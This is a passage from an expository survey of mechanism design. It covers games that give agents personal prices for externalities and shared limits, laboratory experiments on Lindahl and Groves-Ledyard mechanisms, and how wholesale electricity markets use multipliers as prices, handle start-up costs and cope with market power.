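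Xie and colleagues offer two reasons why this may matter less in practice. One is that suppliers earn less when they all lie. If each supplier chooses its best lie against the others' lies, the profits fall to 7.11, 2.78 and 0.44. (Supplier 1 would have to claim a cost slightly below zero.) They conclude that honesty is the most reliable policy, but by their own formulas each supplier does best by lying, even though all of them would be better off if nobody lied. If supplier 1 alone went back to the truth, its profit would fall further, to 6.32.

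Their other reason is that a supplier in a complicated network can't tell which lie would raise its profit. They simulated a network with four suppliers, two customers and three types of goods. One supplier could still gain by slightly overstating its costs, but the other three had little to gain by changing their figures in either direction. In 30 further cases all four suppliers changed their figures at random, and their profits sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

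These tests show that a supplier that lies without knowing the others' costs may gain or lose by it. They are weaker evidence about a supplier that has learned those costs from repeated rounds of price-setting, and four suppliers are too few to show how the incentive to lie changes as networks grow.

### A game in which others set each agent's price

Sharma and Teneketzis repair the problem by taking each agent's price out of its own hands. Their game is for agents who affect one another directly and share no limit, so the three transmitters have unlimited power here and the optimum is (6, 5, 4). For each action that affects it, an agent sends a network operator two numbers:

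- a proposal for the level of that action, which may be any number at all
- a price quote, which must be zero or more.

Take agent 1's power, which affects all three agents. Write b_1, b_2 and b_3 for their proposals and q_1, q_2 and q_3 for their quotes. The operator sets a_1 to the average of the three proposals. It then places the agents in a circle, so that agent 2 follows agent 1, agent 3 follows agent 2, and agent 1 follows agent 3. Each agent's price is the quote of the agent that follows it minus the quote of the one after that:

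l_11 = q_2 − q_3, l_21 = q_3 − q_1, l_31 = q_1 − q_2.

No agent's price depends on its own quote. The three prices always add up to zero because each quote is added in one agent's price and subtracted in another's. Quotes of 3, 6 and 0 produce the optimal prices, which are 6 for agent 1 and −3 for each of the others.

Agent 1's tax for this action is

l_11 a_1 + q_1(b_1 − b_2)² − q_2(b_2 − b_3)².

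The first term is the ordinary payment at the personal price. The middle term penalises agent 1 for quoting a high price while proposing a different level from its neighbour in the circle. Without this penalty, agent 1 could quote any price, since its quote would affect only the others. The last term gives agent 1 the penalty that agent 2 pays. Each penalty goes to the previous agent in the circle, so the taxes add up to zero for every set of messages.

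This design needs at least three agents for each action, including the one that takes it. With only two, agent 1's price would be q_2 − q_1, and whenever the two proposals agreed, agent 1 could raise its own quote and cut its price at no cost. Setting each agent's price to the other's quote would prevent this, but the two prices would no longer add up to zero.

The operator has to be a neutral party. Each user hears only messages from its network neighbours, so if a user worked out its own tax, no other user could check it. Somebody must also collect money from the users who owe it and pass it to the rest.

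### Why every equilibrium is optimal

The first of the proof's three steps shows that the penalties are zero at a Nash equilibrium. An agent's quote affects its own payoff only through the penalty q_1(b_1 − b_2)², so at equilibrium either the quote is zero or the two proposals agree. This holds for every agent, so the penalty that each agent receives is also zero, and its tax is just the price times the action.

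Second, each agent can obtain any level it likes at its given prices. If agents 2 and 3 propose 6 and agent 1 wants 7, agent 1 proposes 9, which makes the average 7, and quotes a price of zero to avoid the penalty. At an equilibrium no such change can help, so every agent has its favourite profile at its personal prices. An equilibrium also can't include an action outside an agent's private limit, because that agent would move the average back inside.

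Third, the prices for each action add up to zero. The agents therefore agree on a profile at prices that meet the column-sum condition with mu = 0, so the earlier argument that such agreement implies optimality applies. That argument does not require concave utilities, so every equilibrium of the game is optimal even when utilities are not concave.

The proof that an equilibrium exists relies on concavity. By Claim 5, there are personal prices that support the optimum. The agents can always find non-negative quotes that produce these prices, because the prices depend only on the differences between quotes, so adding a large enough constant to every quote makes them all non-negative without changing the prices. The agents then all propose the optimal levels. If the duality gap is positive, no supporting prices exist, and the game has no equilibrium.

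Agent 3 never reports how much noise harms it in this game, so exaggerating the harm would mean proposing a lower power for agent 1. If agent 3 proposes 3 instead of 6, the average proposal drops to 5, and agent 3 loses 3 in compensation but avoids only 2.75 in harm.

### Hurwicz and Walker

The idea comes from Leonid Hurwicz's *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979), which presents a game whose equilibria give the Lindahl allocation of a public good, balance the budget and leave nobody worse off for taking part. Hurwicz's game is the special case of Sharma and Teneketzis's in which every action affects everybody. Their local version can't be obtained from Hurwicz's game by letting some effects shrink to zero, because the budget then no longer balances. The local version also needs less communication. With 100 users, each affected by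 five actions, each user sends 10 numbers instead of 200.

Mark Walker's *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations* (1981) uses only one number per agent for each public good. The level of the good is the sum of these numbers, and each agent's price is the difference between two other agents' numbers, plus an equal share of any production cost. If agents 1, 2 and 3 send 2, 5 and −1 for agent 1's power, the power is set to their sum, 6, and the agents' prices, before any cost share, are 5 − (−1) = 6, −1 − 2 = −3 and 2 − 5 = −3.

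### Adding a shared limit

Sinha and Anastasopoulos apply the same principle to shared limits. Each agent sends a demand and, for every limit it is subject to, a quote for the price that everyone should pay. If the demands exceed a limit, the mechanism scales them back nearly in proportion until they fit. An agent's tax for a limit on total use has three parts, where P is the average of the other agents' quotes:

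- its allocation times P
- the square of the difference between its own quote and P
- a small constant times P, times its own quote, times the square of the unused capacity.

Each part enforces one of the KKT conditions. The squared difference makes the quotes equal, since an agent that quotes more than the others' average can save money by lowering its quote to that average. The charge for unused capacity makes the price zero when capacity is left over, because if all the agents quoted the same positive price, any of them would save by quoting slightly less. The first part makes each agent's marginal value equal the price, because the agent can adjust its allocation at a price the others have set. Every equilibrium therefore satisfies the planner's conditions.

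When the three transmitters are on separate frequencies, they all quote 7 and demand 5, 3 and 1 units. If agent 1 demanded 6 instead, scaling would give it about 5.4. The extra 0.4 would be worth 2.72 to it and would cost 2.80.

This first version leaves revenue of 63, which the agents may want back. Sinha and Anastasopoulos return it through refunds that depend only on the other agents' messages. In the example, each agent receives half of what the other two pay, so the refunds are 14, 21 and 28, which add up to 63. No agent can change its own refund, so these refunds do not weaken the prices, whereas giving each agent an equal share of the revenue would. A more elaborate refund also balances the budget away from equilibrium if the demands stay within the limits and each limit applies to at least five agents.

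Sinha and Anastasopoulos's theorem covers agents who each care about their own allocation, and groups who share a single public good. Transmitters that share a supply and also hear one another's noise need both kinds of price at once. Sinha and Anastasopoulos sketch this case, giving each agent a list of allocations that must agree with its neighbours' lists, but they don't prove a theorem for it.

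### Getting to the equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a natural prediction when agents know each other's utilities, but here the whole difficulty is that they don't. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013), in *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet*, call this "a serious problem in this entire line of research" and think a model in which agents hold beliefs about one another would be more appropriate. They describe the usual justification for using Nash equilibrium as weak. That justification, which Sharma and Teneketzis also adopt, is that agents adjust their messages over time until nobody wants to change, and that the point where they stop must be an equilibrium.

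This helps only if the agents stop changing their messages. Suppose the agents in Walker's game start one unit away from the equilibrium, with messages of 2, 5 and 0 for agent 1's power, and in each round every agent gives its best reply to the others' previous messages. The total power goes from 7 to 3, 9, 3 and then 45. In the long run, the messages' distance from the equilibrium roughly triples every round, even though the equilibrium is unique.

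The game of Sharma and Teneketzis has a different weakness. Once all the proposals agree, the penalties are zero whatever the quotes are, so each agent is indifferent about its own quote. Agent 3 loses nothing by quoting 1 instead of 0 for agent 1's power. But this lowers agent 1's price from 6 to 5 and agent 2's compensation from 3 to 2, so agent 1 now wants 7 units and agent 2 wants 4, instead of 6 each. The equilibrium therefore depends on each agent choosing the quote that gives other agents the right prices. A far-sighted agent might also choose its quote to influence what the others send later, which a one-round equilibrium does not cover. Sharma and Teneketzis leave open how to find a procedure that converges and how to design games whose equilibria are stable.

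Sinha and Anastasopoulos also leave learning for later work, but their scaling rule addresses a problem that learning would raise. Agents who learn by playing receive real allocations and pay real taxes in every round, so a mechanism for a data network can't allocate more capacity than exists, even while the agents are still learning.

### Paying for the truth

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments require no learning. Every agent reports its whole utility function, the planner chooses the profile that maximizes total reported utility, and each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Agent 3 pays 12.04, because the other two transmitters would reach a total utility of 69.29 without it and get 57.25 with it.

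An agent's payoff is then its own true utility, plus the others' reported utility, minus an amount that it can't influence. The planner maximises the sum of the reported utilities, so an agent that reports truthfully makes the planner maximise the agent's own payoff, whatever the others report. If agent 3 doubled its reported harm under this rule, it would lose 0.45, which equals the drop in total utility.

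The weakness is that the payments can be too large or too small. The three transmitters pay 23.04, 17.79 and 12.04, or 52.88 in all, compared with 36 at personal prices. The operator can't return the money in equal shares, because each agent's report would then affect its own refund. Agent 3 ends up with −4.29, so it would rather switch off if that also spared it the noise. In Lindahl's example the payments fall short, because the richer group would pay 24 and the poorer group 2 for a service that costs 40.

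Sharma and Teneketzis rejected these payments because they do not guarantee a balanced budget, and because sending a general utility function takes infinitely many numbers. Xie and colleagues, whose administrator pays from outside the group, regard them as a serious alternative to own-action prices. Each supplier receives what the task would cost the others if that supplier were absent, minus what the others spend in the chosen plan. In the three-supplier example, the profits are 7.04, 4.17 and 2.04, and the administrator pays 61.08 in total instead of 65.5. If supplier 1 claimed a cost of 1, its profit would now fall to 6.88.

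Either rule can cost the administrator more. In Xie and colleagues' tests on the four-supplier network, the administrator's total cost under the two rules differed by at most 4%, and which rule cost more depended on the demand, the suppliers' capacities and the cost of congestion. The truthful payments also take more computation, because with N participants the group must solve N + 1 planning problems, one with everybody and one without each participant. Whichever participant is left out, the others must be able to finish the task.

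Johari and Tsitsiklis, and separately Yang and Hajek, adapted these payments so that each user reports a single number instead of a function. Sinha and Anastasopoulos point out that the game may then have additional equilibria that are not optimal.

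## Results with human players and in electricity markets

Economists have tested several of these games by paying students to play them. The experimenter gives each player a private formula that turns the group's outcome into money, and so knows the optimum and can measure how far the group ends up from it. Most of the experiments concern a public good, so each group chooses only one quantity.

### Three Lindahl games in the laboratory

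Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, put students in groups of three and had each group choose the quantity of a public good, with the same cost and values in all 40 rounds. The good cost 12 per unit. A quantity x was worth 22x − x² to player 1, 16x − x² to player 2 and 28x − x² to player 3. The three marginal values add up to 66 − 6x, which equals the cost at 9 units, so the Lindahl prices are 4, −2 and 10. Player 2 receives 2 per unit because the good's value to that player peaks at 8 units. At these prices each player gains 81, for a total of 243.

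The students knew only their own formulas. They could try out hypothetical messages on a calculator, and after each round they saw what everyone in the group had sent. At the end, the experimenters drew one round at random and paid six cents for each unit of profit in it, so each player would earn $4.86 at the optimum.

Nine groups played each of three games. In Walker's game, each player makes a single request. In the games that Kim published in 1993 and Chen in 2002, each player also forecasts the total. Both charge players for their own forecasting errors, and Chen's also charges them for the others' errors. The table shows averages over the last 20 rounds.

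| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best total gain | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Distance of a player's payment from its Lindahl payment | 97 | 30 | 408 |
| Money left over or missing after paying for the good | 0 | 48 | 971 |
| Players worse off than with no public good | about 30% | about 5% | about 40% |

The Lindahl payments are 36, −18 and 90, so an average error of 97 is larger than any of them. Even in Kim's game, the typical payment was off by 30. The players came much closer to the right quantity than to the right prices, partly because small errors in quantity reduce the total gain only a little. At 7 units it is still 231.

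Walker's game failed, as expected from its unstable best replies. With these values, best replies would take the total from 10 to 7, then 13, then 1. The real groups did not swing this regularly, but their requests showed no sign of converging in the last ten rounds.

Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, found the same with larger groups. Four groups of five played Walker's game for 50 rounds. In 38 of those rounds, the average result was not detectably better than if the players had bought nothing. In four of the five games in the study, a player's next message was closer to the best reply to the other players' average message over the previous five rounds than to the equilibrium message. Players who behave like this will reach an equilibrium only if their replies lead towards it.

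### What made some games converge

A designer can steer players' replies by penalising those who disagree with the rest. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, varied only the size of such a penalty. In this game, each player proposes an addition to the public good, everyone pays an equal share of the cost, and a player whose proposal differs from the others' average pays extra. Refunds make these extra payments sum to zero across the group. Four groups of five students each played 25 paid rounds with a penalty weight of 1 and about as many with a weight of 100, in varying order. The optimal amount of the public good was 5 units.

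With the low weight, players sent their equilibrium message 38% of the time, and the groups chose exactly 5 units 28% of the time. With the high weight, these figures were 80% and 47%. The groups' total earnings rose less, from 91.1% to 97.7% of the maximum, because they were already close to it.

The weight changes how much a player loses by making a mistake and how players respond to each other. With the weight at 1, player 1's best message at equilibrium was −1, but after rounding, −2 gave the same payoff whenever the others' messages totalled 3 to 5. At this weight, four of the five players should cut their own proposals by 0.44 to 0.77 of a unit for each unit that the others add. If all four do this at once, they overshoot. With the weight at 100, all five should raise their proposals by 0.20 to 0.25 of a unit for each unit that the others add, so their proposals move together.

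A game is supermodular when a higher message from one player always makes higher messages more attractive to the others. If players send several numbers, each player's own numbers must also reinforce one another. When such a game has only one equilibrium, many different ways of learning lead to it.

The penalty has a drawback for anyone who wants personal prices. In Chen and Plott's example, the Lindahl payments would be −5, 0, 5, 10 and 15. At the high-weight equilibrium, all five players send the message 1, nobody pays a penalty, and each pays 5. The quantity is right, but player 1, whom the good harms by 5, pays 5 instead of receiving 5 in compensation.

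In *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria*, Chen and Gazzale (2004) tested a game whose equilibrium does compensate the victim. Of these experiments, it is the closest to a harmful externality between two agents. Player 1 sells x units at 24 each, with production costs of x²/80, and its output harms player 2 by x²/40. Player 1 would produce 960 units if left alone, but the optimum is 320. The marginal harm at the optimum is 16, so player 1 should pay 16 per unit and player 2 should receive 16 per unit.

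Player 1 announces the price per unit that player 2 will receive, player 2 announces the price per unit that player 1 will pay, and then player 1 chooses its output. Both pay a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between the two prices. In each session, twelve students played 60 rounds in pairs that changed every round. Unlike the students in the other experiments, they knew both payoff formulas.

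Player 1's best reply is to match player 2's announcement, while player 2's best reply depends on the weight of its own penalty. Suppose player 1 announces 20, as 44% of players in that role did in the first round. With no penalty, player 2 finds 20 per unit generous and wants more output, so it sets the tax at 14. With a weight of 20, it announces 16 whatever player 1 announces. With a weight of 40, it announces 17, moving part of the way towards player 1's announcement. The game is supermodular at weights of 20 and above.

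| Weight of player 2's penalty | Player 2's announcement within 1 of the correct price | Total earnings, share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 82.5% |
| 18 | 61% | 94.1% |
| 20 | 58% | 90.3% |
| 40 | 65% | 95.7% |

These figures cover the last 20 rounds, with player 1's penalty weight fixed at 20. Without any game, the largest output the experiment allowed would have earned 68.4%. The improvement came before the threshold, and crossing it made no detectable difference, so a game that just misses being supermodular can still work well. In theory, players who repeatedly move in small steps toward their best replies reach the equilibrium at all four weights, so this kind of stability is not enough to predict what people do.

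### Penalties that cost more than the good

Chen's 2002 game is supermodular with the settings that Van Essen and colleagues used, and its players' requests came closest to equilibrium. But the same settings make every small mistake expensive for some player. If the other two players' requests fall one unit short, a player's price rises by 21 per unit. This adds 189 over nine units, more than twice what the player gains at the optimum. If one player's forecast is off by 5 units, each of the others pays 100.

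At equilibrium these charges disappear or cancel out. Away from it, the game collected far too much money in some rounds and far too little in others. Van Essen and colleagues ran more sessions with the smallest settings that keep the game supermodular. The imbalances shrank by 10% to 30%, but in 68% of cases they still exceeded the 243 that the group could gain from the good. The quantities were also further from the optimum.

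Kim's game has much gentler charges. It is not supermodular, but best replies still converge in this example, which may explain why it did nearly as well as Chen's game on quantity and much better on money.

Van Essen and Walker (2018), in *Are We There Yet*, conclude that designers should consider a game's outcomes before it reaches equilibrium, because those outcomes affect the players too. In 1,080 group decisions, none of the three games reached its equilibrium. If every unit of money left over or missing counts as a loss, the average gain over all 40 rounds falls from 164 to 101 in Kim's game and from 163 to −1,051 in Chen's. Counting a surplus as a loss is harsh, but returning it would change the incentives.

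### Proposing a price and a quantity

Van Essen and Walker designed a simpler game. Each player names the price per unit it is willing to pay, which may be negative, and the largest quantity it will accept at that price. If the prices together cover the cost, the group gets the smallest quantity that anyone proposed, and any excess is returned to the players in equal shares. Otherwise the group gets nothing. The budget always balances, and no player pays more per unit than it offered.

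They tested it on 27 new groups of three, with the same values and costs as before. (They write that the students in the earlier experiment were paid for all 40 rounds, whereas the 2012 paper describes payment for one round drawn at random.) The average gain was 175 out of 243, about the same as in Kim's and Chen's games before subtracting the imbalances, and well above both after subtracting them. Fewer than 1% of proposals could have left the proposer worse off than with no public good.

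However, the game has many equilibria. Suppose all three players propose 6 units at prices that add up to exactly 12. A player who asks for 7 units changes nothing, because the smallest proposal sets the quantity, and a player who offers a lower price cancels the project. Nine of the 27 groups settled at an equilibrium like this, with 6 or 7 units and a gain of 216 or 231. None settled at the Lindahl quantity of 9.

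*A mechanism requesting prices and quantities may increase the provision of heterogeneous public goods* (Alberti and Mantilla, 2023) used this game for a project that harms one of its three participants, such as a waste plant in that participant's neighbourhood. Two players value q units at 14q − q². The third, the host, values them at 2q − q², so 3 or more units harm it. Each unit costs 6. The best quantity is 4, with prices of 6, 6 and −6 per unit, which leave all three players equally well off.

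Letting the players chat before they chose led to larger projects but did not make the group more likely to build one, and the other two players kept most of the extra gain. The host could have blocked any project by proposing zero, yet veto threats made up only about 1% of the coded chat. When the equilibrium gave the host larger compensation, chatting had no effect. The Lindahl outcome is an equilibrium here, but the hosts did not bargain hard enough to get it.

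### Truthful reports in practice

Healy also tested a game with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. Four groups of five played it for 50 rounds, and each player reported the two numbers that defined their value for the good. Only 54% of reports were fully truthful, and none of the 200 group decisions had five truthful reports. Earnings were still higher than in any of the other four games.

This is because, for any reports from the others, many false reports lead to the same quantity as the truth, and so to the same payoff. Half of the false reports were very close to one of these. The players had found a best reply without noticing that the truth would be a best reply in every round. Earnings were also high partly because, with the values Healy chose, the payments that nobody gets back were less than 1% of the total at the truthful equilibrium. With the three transmitters, those payments would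 be most of the total.

All these groups had two to five members, and their formulas stayed the same throughout. Such experiments are enough to show that a game can fail, since a rule that students cannot settle into over 50 rounds with fixed formulas is unlikely to do better when costs change every hour. They give little evidence about whether the successful rules would work for a thousand agents, and none of them combined externalities with a shared limit.

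### Prices from multipliers in wholesale electricity

Wholesale electricity markets use multipliers as prices on a far larger scale. In much of the United States, generators tell an independent operator how much they will produce and at what price. The operator finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any power line. At each location, a constraint requires the power flowing in to equal the power flowing out plus the power consumed there. The multiplier on that constraint is the cost of one more unit at that location, and it becomes the price there.

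Suppose identical power lines connect three towns, A, B and C, in a triangle. A plant in A offers power at 20 per unit, a plant in B offers it at 40, and C needs 180 units. Power follows every available path, so two thirds of what A sends to C takes the direct line and one third goes through B. One third of what B sends to C goes through A and then along the line from A to C. If that line can carry only 100 units, the cheapest plan takes 120 units from A, which put 80 on the line, and 60 from B, which put 20 on it.

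Suppose demand at C rises by one unit. The plant at A cannot supply it because the line is full. Instead, B has to produce 2 more units and A 1 less, which leaves the flow on the line unchanged. This costs 2 × 40 − 20 = 60, so the price at C is 60, although no plant bid more than 40. The prices at A and B are 20 and 40, and at these prices neither plant could increase its profit by departing from the plan.

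The multiplier on the full line is also 60. Each unit sent to C takes up two thirds of a unit of the line's capacity if it comes from A and one third if it comes from B, so the price is 40 lower at A than at C, and 20 lower at B. Buyers pay 10,800 and the plants receive 4,800. The remaining 6,000 equals the multiplier times the line's capacity, just as the transmitters' payments equalled the multiplier times the supply.

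Electricity markets use common prices, so two plants in the same town receive the same price per unit. No one faces a price on what another agent does, so if smoke from a plant in one town harms people in another, these prices don't compensate them. Electricity markets therefore test the method's pricing of shared limits but not its personal prices. They don't test even that part in isolation, because operators also send plants production instructions and can charge those that ignore them.

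### Start-up costs and side payments

Power plants often have start-up costs and a minimum output, so prices alone may not lead them to follow the operator's plan. Suppose one plant can produce up to 100 units at 20 each. A second plant costs 1,000 to start and must then produce 50 to 100 units at 30 each. Demand is 120 units, so both must run. The cheapest plan takes 70 units from the first plant and 50 from the second, at a total cost of 3,900.

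One more unit would come from the first plant, so the price is 20. At that price the second plant loses 10 on each of its 50 units and does not recover its start-up cost, for a total loss of 1,500, so its owner would rather keep it off. The operator therefore pays the owner 1,500 on top of the market price, a side payment the industry calls uplift, and recovers the money from other participants. Buyers see only the price of 20, which understates the cost of serving them and is a poor guide to what a new plant could earn.

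The main proposed remedy is convex-hull pricing, which Gribik, Hogan and Pope set out in *Market-Clearing Electricity Prices and Energy Uplift* (2007). It keeps the same plan but chooses the price that minimizes total side payments, which cover both losses and the profits that plants give up by following the plan. In the example this price is 40. The second plant now loses only 500, and the first would earn 600 more by producing 100 units instead of 70. The total falls from 1,500 to 1,100, which equals the duality gap, so no single price could lower it further.

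A higher price can reduce side payments and still raise the total bill. At a price of 20, buyers pay 2,400 for power and 1,500 in uplift, which covers the cost exactly. At a price of 40, they pay 4,800 before any uplift, and the first plant earns a profit of 1,400. Supporters see this as a proper signal that power is scarce, while critics can point out that the first plant did nothing to deserve it. The operator also has to pay or penalise the first plant to stop it from producing the extra 30 units.

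Finding the exact convex-hull price for a large network over a whole day takes a lot of computation, so operators have preferred approximations. Since 2015, MISO, which runs the electricity market in much of the central United States, has used a simplified version in which the price can reflect the costs of some quick-starting plants.

### Sellers who move the price

The results in the triangle example depend on the plants' offers reflecting their costs. Suppose the plant at B offers power at 400 instead of 40. If demand does not react to the price, the plan does not change, because the line still limits A to 120 units and the operator still needs 60 from B. The price at B becomes 400 and the price at C becomes 2 × 400 − 20 = 780. The plant at B earns 21,600 more for the same output. A full line can thus give a modest plant great power over the price, even in a market with many sellers elsewhere.

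*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), by Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, is the best-known measurement of such behaviour. It estimates what prices would have been if every seller had taken them as given. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The paper attributes 59% of the increase to market power, 21% to higher production costs, and 20% to the larger profits that plants with low running costs make in any competitive market when the price rises. In months of lower demand, prices were close to competitive levels.

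California then had prices for a few large zones instead of one for each location, so this is evidence about sellers, not locational pricing. The evidence also depends on how well outsiders can estimate each plant's costs. Still, as in the example, sellers gained most when the system had little spare capacity and could not do without them.

Operators now look for these situations before they set the price. PJM, whose market covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., checks whether it could relieve an overloaded line without a given seller and the two largest other suppliers that can help relieve it. If it could not, PJM can replace the seller's offer with one based on the seller's costs. PJM therefore has to know roughly what those costs are, which a price system was supposed to make unnecessary.
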